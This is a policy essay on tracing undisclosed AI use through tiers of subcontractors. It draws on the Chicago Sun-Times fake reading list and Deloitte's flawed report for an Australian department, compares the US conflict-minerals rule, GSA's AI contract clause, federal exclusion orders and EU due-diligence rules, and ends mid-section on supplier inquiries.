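# Tracing undisclosed AI use through chains of subcontractors

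## Undisclosed AI use in subcontracted work, and the conflict-minerals rule as a precedent

Companies and public bodies buy much of their written, technical and analytical work from outside firms, which pass some of it on to others. The buyer signs a contract with one firm, the prime contractor. The prime contractor's suppliers make up tier 1, their suppliers make up tier 2, and the chain can continue for several more tiers. A firm usually knows whom it hired but knows much less about the people its suppliers hired. This problem existed long before chatbots, but they have made it worse because anyone in the chain can now hand part of a job to an AI system in a few minutes. The buyer may well care, because the system can invent facts and the worker may have typed confidential material into it.

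Undisclosed AI use is the use of AI, without the buyer's knowledge, on work covered by a disclosure duty. Someone may have hidden it, or the firm that should have reported it may not have known. Ignorance is a particular risk with embedded AI, meaning AI inside an ordinary product such as a word processor or a translation service, because the user may not think of it as AI. A buyer can address the problem by contract, requiring the prime contractor to report AI use and adding a flow-down clause, which obliges a firm to put the same duty into its own subcontracts. Suppliers typically respond with attestations, which are signed statements about their own conduct that nobody else has checked.

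There is little direct evidence on how much AI use a buyer can find this way, but plenty on a similar exercise. Under a 2012 rule, companies that report to the US securities regulator have had to trace "conflict minerals" through many tiers of suppliers. These are four metals (tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold) whose trade has financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC). This section first describes how two recent cases of undisclosed AI use came to light, then turns to that rule.

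### The Chicago Sun-Times reading list

On 18 May 2025 the Chicago Sun-Times carried a 64-page summer supplement called "Heat Index", which included a list of recommended books. The listed authors were all real, but more than half of the books did not exist. The invented books included a climate novel called *Tidewater*, attributed to Isabel Allende, and a thriller about an AI that secretly steers world events, attributed to Andy Weir.

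The newspaper's circulation department, hoping to save money, bought the supplement from King Features, a syndicator owned by the magazine group Hearst, according to Ragan's *Chicago Sun-Times learns artificial intelligence the hard way*. The newspaper's journalists were not involved. King had given the job to a freelancer, Marco Buscaglia. He said in an interview in IBJ's *Major newspapers ran summer reading list with book titles made up* that he started writing in February for a March deadline and did not know which newspapers would run the pages. He asked a chatbot for book titles (ChatGPT or Claude, he could not remember which) and did not check them. In the terms above, the newspaper was the buyer, King the prime contractor and Buscaglia a tier-1 supplier.

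Buscaglia knew about the AI use, but by King's account nobody above him did. In a statement to the newspaper's owner, the nonprofit Chicago Public Media, King said that it had a strict policy against AI-created content, that the policy covered freelancers, and that Buscaglia had not disclosed his AI use (Fox 32 Chicago, *Chicago Sun-Times issues response after publication of fake book list*). Chicago Public Media had never reviewed King's inserts. Its spokesman, Victor Lim, told 404 Media that it assumed an editor at King had already gone through them because they came from a newspaper publisher (*Viral AI-Generated Summer Guide Printed by Chicago Sun-Times*). Buscaglia recalls that King apparently took his first draft without substantive changes. If he is right, the newspaper was relying on King to check the material, and King was relying on Buscaglia, who had not checked it.

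Readers found the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer had printed the same supplement on 15 May, as it acknowledged in *A syndicated supplement published in The Inquirer had AI-generated content* (2025), but the exposure began only on the evening of 19 May, when a book blogger posted the Sun-Times page and pointed out that many of the titles were fake. A follower reposted it at 6:04 the next morning. At 8:44 an executive alerted the owner's chief executive, Melissa Bell, who at first took the page for a joke. 404 Media published *Chicago Sun-Times Prints AI-Generated Summer Reading List With Books That Don't Exist*, which included Buscaglia's admission, at 10:46. Other journalists then checked the rest of the supplement. In *At Least Two Newspapers Syndicated AI Garbage*, Beres and Warzel (2025) found a quotation attributed to a supposed national park official who had never worked for the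 park service, and another attributed to a Cornell food anthropologist of whom Cornell had no record.

No contractual duty to disclose AI use played any part in this, and the press accounts mention no such term in the licence between the newspaper and King. King banned AI use, which gives a freelancer a strong reason to keep quiet, since admitting it means losing the work, as Buscaglia did. He also told Beres and Warzel that he had seen freelance rates as low as $15 for 500 words and that he wrote late at night after a day job, so the temptation to save time was considerable. He admitted the AI use as soon as reporters asked, but by then the invented titles had given him away, so his candour in May is weak evidence of what he would have told King in March.

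The Sun-Times has since added a standards team to review licensed material, and it now labels that material as coming from outside. These measures may catch errors, but they would do less to catch AI use that produced none.

### Deloitte's report for an Australian department

The other case involved no subcontractor. In December 2024 Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte, for about A$440,000, to review the computer system that automates penalties for people on welfare benefits. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025.

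The department knew about some of the AI use. In a letter of 2 September to Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) said that its team had proposed a ChatGPT-based tool for analysing the system's code and set out the risks, and that DEWR had assessed and approved the proposal. The tool ran on DEWR's own licence. This is roughly how disclosure should work. At the end of the job, however, the team also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house assistant, to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. Staff reviewed the output and corrected some errors but missed others.

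Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed errors in Deloitte's report for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR). The report cited books that did not exist and quoted a passage that was not in the Federal Court judgment it cited. On 22 August a journalist from the Australian Financial Review sent DEWR a list of bad references, and an official forwarded it to Deloitte that afternoon, asking for an answer by close of business. DEWR had not known about the errors until then. Its secretary, Natalie James, told senators, "My people should not be checking a third-party provider's footnotes", The Nightly reported. Most buyers of expert work share her view, so such errors reach the public before anyone on the buyer's side checks for them.

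Information passed slowly even between the two parties to one contract. Deloitte assured the Department of Finance that DEWR had heard about "the nature and cause of the errors". DEWR's deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, disagreed in a letter of 8 September, which DEWR (2025) later released. She wrote that Deloitte's staff had apologised for poorly transcribed citations but had never attributed them to generative AI. DEWR had commissioned the report, yet it learned the cause of the errors from Deloitte's letter to Finance. Rishniw also recorded Deloitte's acknowledgement that it had not followed its internal policy on telling clients about AI use. She asked the firm to repay the last instalment, A$97,587.11, because of that lapse and because the report fell short of professional standards. She did not cite a contract term on AI. Deloitte discussed only the clause on "Significant Events", and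 argued that the matter did not qualify.

The published correction added to the confusion. The revised report, released in October, included a new note saying that Deloitte had used a generative AI tool chain hosted by DEWR. *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report* (Tadros and Karp, 2025) reported that Rudge read this as a confession that an AI had done the core analysis without disclosure. He was right that readers of the first version had no way of knowing about the tool, but the department knew because it had approved it. The letters trace the bad citations to the two publishing tasks. Yet the revisions Deloitte listed for DEWR on 26 September included a methodology note on the approved tool and none on the tools that had caused the bad citations. A member of the public who read only the corrected report would have learned about the approved tool but not about the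 ones behind the errors.

On 27 October the Department of Finance asked Deloitte how the firm had satisfied itself that similar problems did not "remain undetected elsewhere", and wrote to every Commonwealth agency that had hired Deloitte in the previous year. Its inquiry into whether Deloitte had breached the supplier code of conduct was still open in December 2025, according to amediadragon's *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report* (2025), a repost of an Australian Financial Review story.

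In both cases, the AI use was exposed because anyone could look up a reference and fail to find it. If the chatbot had recommended real novels, or Deloitte's tools had formatted the citations correctly, nobody outside would have heard about it. The cases are therefore a poor guide to how common undisclosed use is, since only those with visible errors become public. They are also a weak test of disclosure clauses, because the companies had internal policies instead of such clauses. They do show that a policy at one firm did not ensure that the next firm up the chain learned of the AI use, even with only one contract between them.

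### An example with 105 firms

Many chains are longer than these two, and it is useful to have one with fixed numbers. Suppose a buyer hires one prime contractor. The prime contractor divides the work among 5 tier-1 suppliers. Each of those uses 4 suppliers, which gives 20 firms at tier 2, and each of the 20 uses 4 more, which gives 80 at tier 3. Below the prime contractor there are then

5 + 20 + 80 = 105 firms.

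The numbers are invented, and real chains are less regular. A firm may work for two suppliers at once, and one branch may have five tiers while another has only one. But the example has the important feature that most firms are far from the buyer. The prime contractor deals directly with 5 of the 105. The other 100, about 95 percent, have no contract with it, and 80 of them are in the bottom tier, which might include freelancers in Buscaglia's position.

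The buyer signs only one contract, but for a disclosure duty to reach every firm, the clause has to appear in 106: the buyer's own, 5 at tier 1, 20 at tier 2 and 80 at tier 3. If one tier-1 supplier forgets to pass the clause on, the duty does not reach its 4 suppliers or the 16 firms below them, which together make up 19 percent of the chain. The same omission by a tier-2 firm leaves out 4 firms. A report from a tier-3 firm passes through a tier-2 firm, a tier-1 firm and the prime contractor before the buyer sees it, and each of them can lose it, shorten it or decide that it does not matter.

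### How the conflict-minerals rule works

US manufacturers have been working through chains of this kind since 2013, the first reporting year under the minerals rule. Congress imposed the duty in section 1502 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of July 2010, and left the details to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates companies that sell securities to the public. The SEC adopted its rule in August 2012. The statute covers gold and the ores of tin, tantalum and tungsten from the DRC and the nine countries that border it. It was meant to cut the income of armed groups in the eastern DRC through publicity. The SEC's *Conflict Minerals* (2012) describes a 2008 Senate bill that would have gone further and banned imports of certain products containing ore mined by abusive armed groups. The law that Congress passed lets companies keep buying such minerals if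 they investigate and report.

The procedure has three steps, illustrated here by a company that sells laptops with tin solder in their circuit boards.

The company first asks whether a conflict mineral is "necessary to the functionality or production" of something it makes or contracts with others to make. The tin in solder qualifies because solder holds the circuits together. The SEC set no minimum amount, so even a few grams count. It did exempt companies that only put their own brand on someone else's generic product. By that logic, a newspaper that prints its logo on a syndicated supplement, written for no particular city, would have had no duty to investigate where the supplement came from.

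The company must then make a reasonable inquiry into the tin's country of origin. This legal standard requires a good-faith search but not certainty. The laptop company has probably never dealt with a mine or a smelter, so it asks the firm that assembles its laptops, which asks the maker of the circuit boards, which asks the maker of the solder, which should be able to name the smelters that supplied the tin. If the inquiry gives the company no reason to think that the tin came from the DRC or its neighbours, or if the tin came from scrap, the company describes the inquiry briefly in a public filing called Form SD and need do nothing more until the following year.

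If the company knows or has reason to believe that the tin may have come from the region and may not be scrap, it must carry out due diligence, a further investigation into where the mineral came from and who handled it. It must follow a recognised framework, which in practice means guidance from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, and present the results in a Conflict Minerals Report. Congress originally required the report to be independently audited and to describe any products the company could not call "DRC conflict free", the facilities that processed the minerals, and the company's efforts to locate the mine. The SEC expected some companies to fail at this stage through no fault of their own, so for the first two years, or four for smaller companies, it let them report a result of "DRC conflict undeterminable", meaning that they had inquired and still could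 not tell.

The conflict-minerals rule applies only to companies that file with the SEC. No US law obliges a solder maker to answer a circuit-board maker's questions, and a small private firm in another country may have no reason to answer beyond wanting to keep its customer. Compliance staff use the term "non-response" for a missing answer or one too incomplete to use, and a buyer asking suppliers about AI would get non-responses for the same reason.

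### The courts, the SEC and the position in 2026

The last step is largely no longer required. The National Association of Manufacturers and other business groups sued, and on 14 April 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, DC upheld most of the rule but decided that Congress and the SEC could not force companies to declare that their products had "not been found to be 'DRC conflict free'". The court reasoned that this was not a neutral statement of fact, and that requiring it violated the First Amendment by making companies describe their own goods as morally tainted. It confirmed the ruling on rehearing in August 2015. Meanwhile, the SEC's staff had told companies that they did not have to use any of the labels, and that they needed an audit only if they chose to call a product "DRC conflict free".

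The ruling limits what a government may compel, but a private buyer can still require a similar label by contract. A legislature that wanted suppliers to mark their work as AI-made would have to take the ruling into account, although a bare statement that a firm used a named tool looks much closer to plain fact than the label the court rejected.

In April 2017 a lower court sent the rule back to the SEC, and the agency's corporate finance staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement action against companies that skipped due diligence and the Conflict Minerals Report. There have been no notable regulatory changes since, according to *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden. Companies still have to inquire in good faith into the origin of their minerals and file a short account of what they did and found, but the due diligence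 and report that were meant to follow are in practice voluntary.

The remaining requirements may also be ended or waived. On 2 June 2026, French Hill and Bill Huizenga, the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026), wrote to President Trump urging him to determine whether the Washington Accords, the US-brokered agreements between the DRC and Rwanda, and other developments in the region provide a basis for ending the disclosure requirements. If they do not, Hill and Huizenga want him to have the requirements revised or waived on national-security grounds, which the statute also allows. To end the requirements, the president must certify that no armed groups are still directly involved in the minerals trade and benefiting from it. Hill and Huizenga offer little evidence of this, and they quote the Government Accountability Office's finding that the rule has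 not reduced violence in the DRC. Most of their case concerns expense, harm to Congolese miners, and competition with China in a region that American firms have left rather than investigate their suppliers, a response known as market exit. These arguments support a national-security waiver much better, but a waiver must expire within two years.

Despite its troubles, the conflict-minerals rule is the best available precedent for tracing AI use through subcontractors. It put a duty on the firm at the top while the facts lay several contracts below, with firms that owed the top firm nothing, and every year since 2014 companies have publicly filed descriptions of how far they got. Three differences make the AI case harder. First, metal is physical, and nearly all of it goes through a limited number of smelters and refiners, where an auditor can compare stocks with paperwork. A paragraph that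 a chatbot drafted and a person tidied up contains no material to trace. Second, a smelter needs time to change where it buys its ore, so an answer that was true in January is probably still true in March, but a freelancer can start using a chatbot at any time. Third, AI use is common. Under the minerals rule, many companies can stop after the inquiry into origin because they can honestly report no sign of minerals from the region. Deloitte built MyAssist for its staff's day-to-day work, and a supplier with a tool like that would nearly always have reason to believe that someone had used AI on the job. If buyers copied the minerals procedure unchanged, a large share of the 105 firms would have to go on to due diligence, the most expensive step and the one that the SEC's staff stopped enforcing for metals.

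## Defining which AI uses must be disclosed and how far down the duty reaches

Whoever drafts a disclosure duty must decide which uses of AI count, which firms must answer, and how hard each firm has to look. Those choices largely determine how many firms in a chain have to investigate and what they report. In 2026, the US General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that agencies across the federal government buy through, published three versions of an AI clause that would have revealed very different amounts of AI use.

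### What a drafter has to decide

A disclosure rule modeled on the minerals rule, which sets no minimum amount, would cover any use of AI, even a spelling suggestion. Such a rule is easy to state, and it doesn't let suppliers decide that a use was too small to mention. But it would also overwhelm buyers with trivial disclosures, and suppliers would soon settle on a stock phrase such as "we use various AI tools".

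The usual alternative is to cover only material use, which works if the clause defines "material". A workable definition would count a use as material if the AI produced words, figures, images or code that reach the buyer, or if someone gave it the buyer's confidential information. Deloitte's use of AI on the case summary and the citations would meet this definition, although a busy team could easily regard both tasks as clerical. If the clause left the word undefined, the firm would decide for itself which uses were material.

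The drafter must also choose between covering AI in the finished product and covering AI that the supplier's staff used to make it. A help-desk chatbot, for example, is part of the product and keeps making mistakes after the buyer has paid for it. The Sun-Times reading list was printed text that contained no AI system, even though AI was used to produce it, so a clause limited to what the supplier delivers would not have covered it.

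It is harder to decide whether a disclosure clause should cover AI embedded in ordinary software. If it does, nearly every firm with a recent word processor will have something to report. Excluding embedded AI leaves a gap that grows each time a software company adds a writing assistant to an ordinary program, even though the same model can write the same paragraph through a chat website or a button in a document editor. A drafter can avoid part of the problem by defining AI use by what the software does, such as generating some of the text, regardless of which product contains the feature.

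Drafters have to decide how many tiers the duty covers. A duty that stops at tier 1 misses most of the chain, while one that reaches every tier depends on every firm passing it on. They can also select firms by what they do, such as only those that write part of the deliverable or handle the buyer's data. This would exclude a caterer at tier 1 but include a freelancer at tier 3 who does such work.

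The standard of knowledge has the most effect on what the buyer learns. If King Features had owed the Sun-Times a duty to report only the AI use it knew about, it could have complied by reporting nothing, because by its own account it did not know what its freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had done. If the duty had covered all AI use, King would have breached it without knowing. A reasonable-inquiry standard would have required King to ask Buscaglia whether he had used AI, though nobody can now say how he would have answered.

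An actual-knowledge standard gives firms a reason not to ask about AI use, and a long chain makes this worse because every firm in it can honestly report nothing. An unqualified standard puts the whole risk on the prime contractor, which may raise its price, refuse the work, or sign without knowing whether it can comply. A reasonable-inquiry standard falls between the two and suits a chain of small firms best, provided the clause specifies whom each firm must ask, what it must ask them and what record it must keep.

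### Asking for more than a yes or no

The obvious question to ask everyone in a chain is "Did you use AI?" In a global survey that the consulting firm McKinsey published in November 2025, 88 percent of respondents said their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, found lower use in 2025, at 20 percent of EU firms with ten or more employees and about 55 percent of large firms. The surveys asked different groups and defined use differently, and both are a year old, while AI use has been rising quickly. Neither covers a freelancer like Buscaglia well.

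About 92 of the 105 firms would answer yes at McKinsey's rate, and 21 would at Eurostat's. Even at the lower rate, if each firm's chance of using AI were independent of the rest, the chance that none of the 105 used it would be 0.8^105, or less than one in a billion. A buyer who asks the prime contractor whether anyone in the chain uses AI therefore already knows the answer is yes. Asking a single firm is not much more useful, since a firm that uses AI somewhere in its business may not have used it on this job.

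Clients learn more by asking which system and version a contractor used, for which task, and with whose data. Deloitte's client, DEWR, had approved the AI tool for analysing code, so the department would have learned nothing new from a truthful yes to "Did you use AI?" If the department had asked about tasks, Deloitte would have had to mention the citations, and an official would have known which pages to check.

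Knowing which task the AI did helps the buyer judge where errors are likely, and knowing what data it was given shows whether anything confidential left the supplier's hands. The system and version matter mostly later, when a vendor admits a fault in a particular model or a government bans a company's products, and the buyer has to work out which past jobs are affected. Software vendors often replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name, so "ChatGPT" alone may cover several models in a year.

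The detail also has to be disclosed early. Buscaglia could not say afterwards which chatbot he had used, though he could easily have written it down at the time. A clause requiring a short note on delivery will get better answers than an inquiry after something has gone wrong, although a longer form may get fewer replies.

### The GSA clause in three versions

GSA's clause 552.239-7001 was mainly meant to protect government data that passes through AI systems, and disclosure was one of its many duties. The main choices changed as follows.

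| | March 2026 draft | June 2026 draft | Final clause, effective 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts it applies to | Contracts for "Artificial Intelligence capabilities" | Contracts where a language model will process government data | Contracts where the government buys a product with a language model as a material feature |
| Contractor's internal use | Included if part of performing the contract | Included if government data goes through the model, unless the model's role is "incidental" | Excluded, unless the contracting officer identifies the tool |
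| AI in ordinary software | No exception | Excluded in a "common commercial product" | Included if the government is buying the software |
| Firms behind the contractor | Every direct or indirect AI provider | Firms in four defined roles | Subcontractors that work on the model and handle government data |
| Systems the contractor must disclose | All AI systems used, within 30 days of award | All language models "used or made available", within 120 days of starting work if the contract sets no date | None where use stays internal |

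The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was the broadest. It required contractors to disclose "all AI systems used in performance of this contract", with no exception for small uses or for uses they could not know about. It also made them responsible for the conduct of any "Service Provider", meaning a firm that "directly or indirectly provides, operates, or licenses an AI system", whether or not that firm was a subcontractor. Suppose a consultancy used a transcription app from one company that ran on a second company's model in a third company's data centre. The consultancy would have had to make sure all three followed the clause, and to give the government 30 days' notice before adding a fourth.

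Even this draft might not have covered much everyday AI use. GSA told its contracting officers, who sign and manage federal contracts, to insert the clause in contracts for AI capabilities, and few people would describe a contract to review a welfare computer system that way. But the clause itself covered AI that a contractor was "providing or using", and Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* advised firms to prepare even if they only used AI in performing other contracts. The clause also required little disclosure. The contractor had to name its systems and state whether anyone had configured them to comply with foreign or commercial rules, but it did not have to say which system it used for which task, so most firms would have submitted a list of well-known products.

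GSA's second version, published on 17 June, narrowed the clause to language models and exempted two cases, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). One was a model embedded in a common commercial product such as a word processor or a map navigation system. The other was a model whose function was "incidental to the primary purpose of the core requirement being procured", a phrase that GSA did not define. A contractor's internal use of a model could still fall under the clause. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026), in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*, gave the example of a professional-services firm that uses another company's model to prepare its deliverables. If government data went through the model, the clause might apply even though the government was not buying AI.

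The June draft also replaced the single "Service Provider" role with four roles, each with its own flow-down clause. A developer trains the model, an operator hosts it, an integrator configures it for a particular use, and a service provider delivers the finished application to the government. Prime contractors had to identify each supplier's role and pass on the matching clause. All four roles involve making or running AI. A subcontractor who uses a chatbot to write a chapter has none of these roles, so the prime contractor had no clause to pass on to it.

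This points to a difficulty with every version of the clause. GSA was tracing the suppliers of the AI, while a buyer worried about undisclosed use needs to trace the suppliers of the work. The two chains meet wherever somebody uses a chatbot for the work. A well-drafted duty to disclose "use" can find that point by following the suppliers of the work. Finding it by following the suppliers of the AI is almost impossible, because an AI company has millions of customers and usually doesn't know which of them is working on a federal report. Pullin and colleagues similarly observed that AI providers may not know they are supporting a federal contract.

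The time limit was also generous. If a contract set no date, the contractor had 120 days from the start of work to disclose its models. Buscaglia began writing in February, so on that timetable he would not have had to disclose anything until June, after his list was in print.

### Objections from industry

GSA received more than 75 comments on the June draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), sent on behalf of firms that sell to the government, reviewed the text almost line by line. The Coalition asked GSA to delete the words "or made available" from the disclosure duty, objecting that they would have forced a large company to list every language model its staff could open, including those nobody had used on the contract, and officials to read the list. It wanted GSA to keep the duty to disclose models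 actually used, which it thought sufficient for the government's purposes.

In the same letter, the Coalition warned that without a definition of "incidental", contracting officers would apply the clause to staff who used commercial tools for drafting, summarising, research or help with code. It proposed a bright-line test that would exclude AI tools used to produce a professional-services deliverable when the contract did not call for AI. That exclusion would have covered consultancy reports and made the duty much less important. The Coalition's argument has some merit, because the clause also imposed duties on data ownership, licences and audit logs that make little sense for someone using AI to tidy a paragraph. But for internal use, a drafter could have kept a short disclosure duty and dropped the others.

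Critics considered the exception for embedded AI too narrow. The June clause would have exempted a model built into a program but might have covered the same model reached over the internet, although the risk to government data was the same. The Coalition recommended exempting both. BSA, a software industry association, also wanted a wider exception for commercial products, and wanted GSA to limit the clause to companies that develop language models.

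The most practical objection concerned the flow-downs. GSA allowed a contractor to show due diligence either by passing the requirements to its AI suppliers or by obtaining a signed attestation from someone with authority at each one. According to the Coalition, the big AI companies sell on standard terms that customers cannot negotiate, and they do not sign statements for individual contracts. The Coalition suggested that contractors rely on documents the companies already publish, such as security certifications, or that GSA negotiate terms centrally and keep a list of accepted providers. The central list is the better idea for a duty of this kind, because a handful of companies supply most of the models and the government has far more bargaining power than a small contractor. It resembles the minerals rule's reliance on smelters as a choke point. The list would help with the terms on which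 AI companies handle data, but not with finding out who used their products.

The flow-down duties were also hard to apply to developers of open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. Anyone can download such a model and run it without signing anything with its developer, so there is often no contract to put a clause in. The Professional Services Council, a contractors' association, called the duties unworkable for these developers and warned about the burden on small businesses (PSC, 2026). Nvidia's Bruce Andrews proposed a different principle: "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship."

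Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, accepted that attestations could be a practical substitute for flow-downs but pointed out that the government would then depend heavily on other firms' statements being accurate and complete.

### The final clause and the uses it misses

GSA adopted much of this. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reported that the clause now applies only when the government is buying AI. It does not cover tools that a contractor uses internally, unless the contractor delivers them to the government or gives it access, or the contracting officer identifies them. The law firm Wiley, in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), calls the clause "self-deleting." An official can include it in a contract as a precaution, and it no longer applies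 if the contractor's use of language models stays within its own systems.

The duty to disclose applies only where the clause does. The March draft's requirement to report every AI system used in performing a contract therefore no longer covers the most common kind of use, in which a contractor's employee asks a model for help with a document. If the 105 firms in the example were writing a report for a federal agency, the clause would bind none of them unless the agency was also buying an AI product or the contracting officer had named a tool. If Deloitte had done its work for an American agency under this clause, it would not have had to disclose its use of ChatGPT and MyAssist on the citations.

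Two changes, however, made the requirements stricter. The final text expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools when the government buys them, which largely removes the word-processor exception for products. Contractors must also now use "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors, whereas the June draft required only due diligence. They can show compliance through flow-down clauses, subcontractors' attestations and records of their own checks.

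"Best efforts" is a demanding phrase, but it applies to a smaller group. GSA dropped the four roles, and the flow-down now goes to subcontractors that design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor a language model which processes government data as part of the product. The definition of a subcontractor includes a firm that supplies another subcontractor, so the duty can reach several tiers down, but only along the branch where the AI is. This is a sensible limit, and a drafter concerned with AI use could adapt it by changing the test from firms that work on the model to firms that write part of the deliverable.

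GSA also narrowed the duty to report breaches. The June version required a contractor to tell the contracting officer within 72 hours of "any known non-adherence". The Coalition complained that this would cover trivial paperwork errors, and the final clause requires notice only of a material violation.

Much of the public reaction concerned other parts of the text. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, said "Hallelujah" to GSA's removal of most references to "unbiased AI principles". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, called the final terms a stronger foundation for protecting government data. GSA's narrowing is reasonable for that purpose, but it leaves one gap, because an employee who pastes an agency's documents into a chatbot is also using AI internally. Other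 federal rules on handling sensitive information may cover that employee, but this clause would not require disclosure of the incident.

The position could still change. GSA issued the clause as a "class deviation", a policy that takes effect before formal rulemaking, and must take public comments again before adding it permanently to its regulations. Until then, an agency that wants to know how its contractors use AI in their own work has to identify the tools it cares about or write its own question.

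### A ban that reaches every tier

A government that wants to keep one company's technology out of its supply chain has a much stronger reason to look below tier 1. In early 2026 the Department of War, as the US Defense Department now calls itself, fell out with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* recounts that the dispute reportedly began when the department insisted on the right to use Anthropic's model for "all lawful purposes". The department excluded Claude, and the government ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology.

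The government's standard contract clause for such exclusions is FAR 52.204-30, part of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs most federal purchasing. It implements orders issued under a 2018 supply-chain security law that lets officials exclude a named company or product. A contractor may not supply an excluded item to the government or use it in performing the contract. So a contractor that drafts a report with a banned model can break this clause even though GSA's clause would not require it to disclose the model.

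At least once every three months, the prime contractor checks SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, for new orders. If it finds one that could affect its supply chain, it makes a reasonable inquiry into whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers. If it has, or if a subcontractor at any tier reports that it has, the prime contractor must notify the government within 3 business days, identifying the contract, the order and the product. Within 10 business days it must follow up with what it has done, or recommends doing, to deal with the problem. The contractor must also put the substance of the clause into all its subcontracts, including those for ordinary commercial products, and each subcontractor must do the same.

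On paper this reaches all 105 firms, but the inquiry it requires is much more modest. FAR 52.204-30 defines a reasonable inquiry as one designed to uncover information "in the entity's possession" and expressly does not require an audit, so a contractor can satisfy the definition by searching its own records. The minerals rule uses nearly the same words for a good-faith search that in practice means writing to suppliers. Subcontractors also do not have to make the quarterly check, so a tier-3 firm may not know that an order exists unless someone above it in the chain tells it.

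AI makes that weakness worse. A firm that has bought a banned router will have an invoice, but it may have no record of an employee paying for a chatbot from a personal account. If a vendor doesn't disclose that its software runs on a banned company's model, the firm may have only the vendor's name. The three-month interval between checks leaves another gap. If officials issue an order the day after a contractor's check, the contractor can continue for almost three months before the clause requires another, unless a contracting officer tells it to check sooner.

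One advantage of a ban over a general duty of disclosure is that the question is specific. "Did you use Claude on this contract?" is easier to answer than "Did you use AI?", and a yes has a clear consequence. That consequence also gives a subcontractor a reason to say no, and some firms have found it simpler to drop Claude altogether. Anthropic challenged its exclusion, and courts ruled in the dispute in August and September 2026. The tracing procedure does not depend on that litigation, because it is the same for any company named in an order.

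### European rules on how far a duty reaches

Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, a supplier that handles personal data for a client needs the client's written authorisation before it brings in another company, known as a sub-processor, to handle that data. The client may approve each sub-processor separately or give a general approval, in which case the supplier must announce additions and replacements so that the client can object. The supplier must impose the same data-protection duties on the sub-processor by contract, and it remains fully liable to the client if the sub-processor fails to meet them. In an October 2024 opinion, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, said that clients should have the name, address and contact person of every processor and sub-processor readily available, however long the chain.

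An AI company that receives a client's personal data from a supplier will often be a sub-processor, so its name should appear on a list before the data moves. This is better than finding out afterwards, and European firms have had years of practice with it. But the requirement applies only when a client's personal data is involved, and Buscaglia's request for summer novels involved none. A supplier that runs a model on its own computers has no new company to list. The list also shows only which companies may receive the client's data, not which tasks the AI performed, and it will not include AI that employees use through private accounts without permission.

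Under Article 25 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a "high-risk" AI system, such as one that ranks job applicants, and the firms that supply its components must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs to meet its legal duties. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. A company that puts its own name on a high-risk system already on the market also becomes responsible as its provider. The minerals rule, by contrast, excuses a company that only adds its brand to someone else's generic product. The EU's approach seems better for tracing, because a buyer usually has the most bargaining power over the firm whose name is on the goods.

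Article 25 would still not have helped the Sun-Times or DEWR, because it covers information passed between firms that build an AI system, and a newspaper supplement is not an AI system. In November 2025, the European Commission also proposed postponing the Act's high-risk rules.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive comes closest to the minerals rule in ambition. It requires large companies to look for human-rights abuses and environmental damage in their own operations and among their business partners, but it does not cover AI use as such. As adopted in 2024, it covered indirect as well as direct suppliers, and would eventually have applied to EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million.

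The EU began cutting back its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive before it took effect. In February 2025 the Commission proposed that companies should normally investigate only their direct partners, and look further down only if they had plausible information about a problem there. Of the 105 firms, a company would have started with 5. The final amendments, adopted in early 2026, instead let companies use reasonably available information to identify where in the chain harm is most likely, and then investigate those areas in depth. If several areas look equally serious, companies may begin with direct partners. The amendments also raised the thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, which removed most of the companies that the 2024 text would have covered.

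Ranking by likely harm would suit AI disclosure better than a cut-off at a fixed tier. A buyer can usually guess which parts of a job are likely to be done with a chatbot, such as literature summaries, translations, routine code and reference lists, and can direct detailed questions to whoever does them, even at tier 3. Another of the amendments would be harder to apply to AI disclosure. To protect smaller firms, the directive now lets companies request information from business partners with fewer than 5,000 employees only if they cannot reasonably get it another way. A company checking for child labour or pollution may be able to consult public reports, satellite images or local campaigners first, but there is seldom anyone except the freelancer to ask about a freelancer's use of a chatbot.

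## Getting answers from suppliers who do not reply

Once the clause is in the contracts, someone has to ask the suppliers, and some will not reply. Many companies covered by the minerals rule publish how many of their suppliers replied, which gives a buyer asking about AI some idea of what to expect.

### How companies run a minerals inquiry

A company starts by deciding whom to ask. Xylem, which makes pumps and water meters, identified the parts of its products that contained or probably contained one of the four metals, and its purchasing staff listed the direct suppliers of those parts. According to Xylem's *Form SD* (2026), it then removed anyone who supplied only packaging, laboratory tests, services, or equipment that does not end up in a product. Allegion, which makes locks, also ranks its suppliers by risk. Its *Conflict Minerals Report* rates makers of electronic components as high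 concern, makers of plain mechanical parts as low concern, and packaging firms and service providers as no concern.

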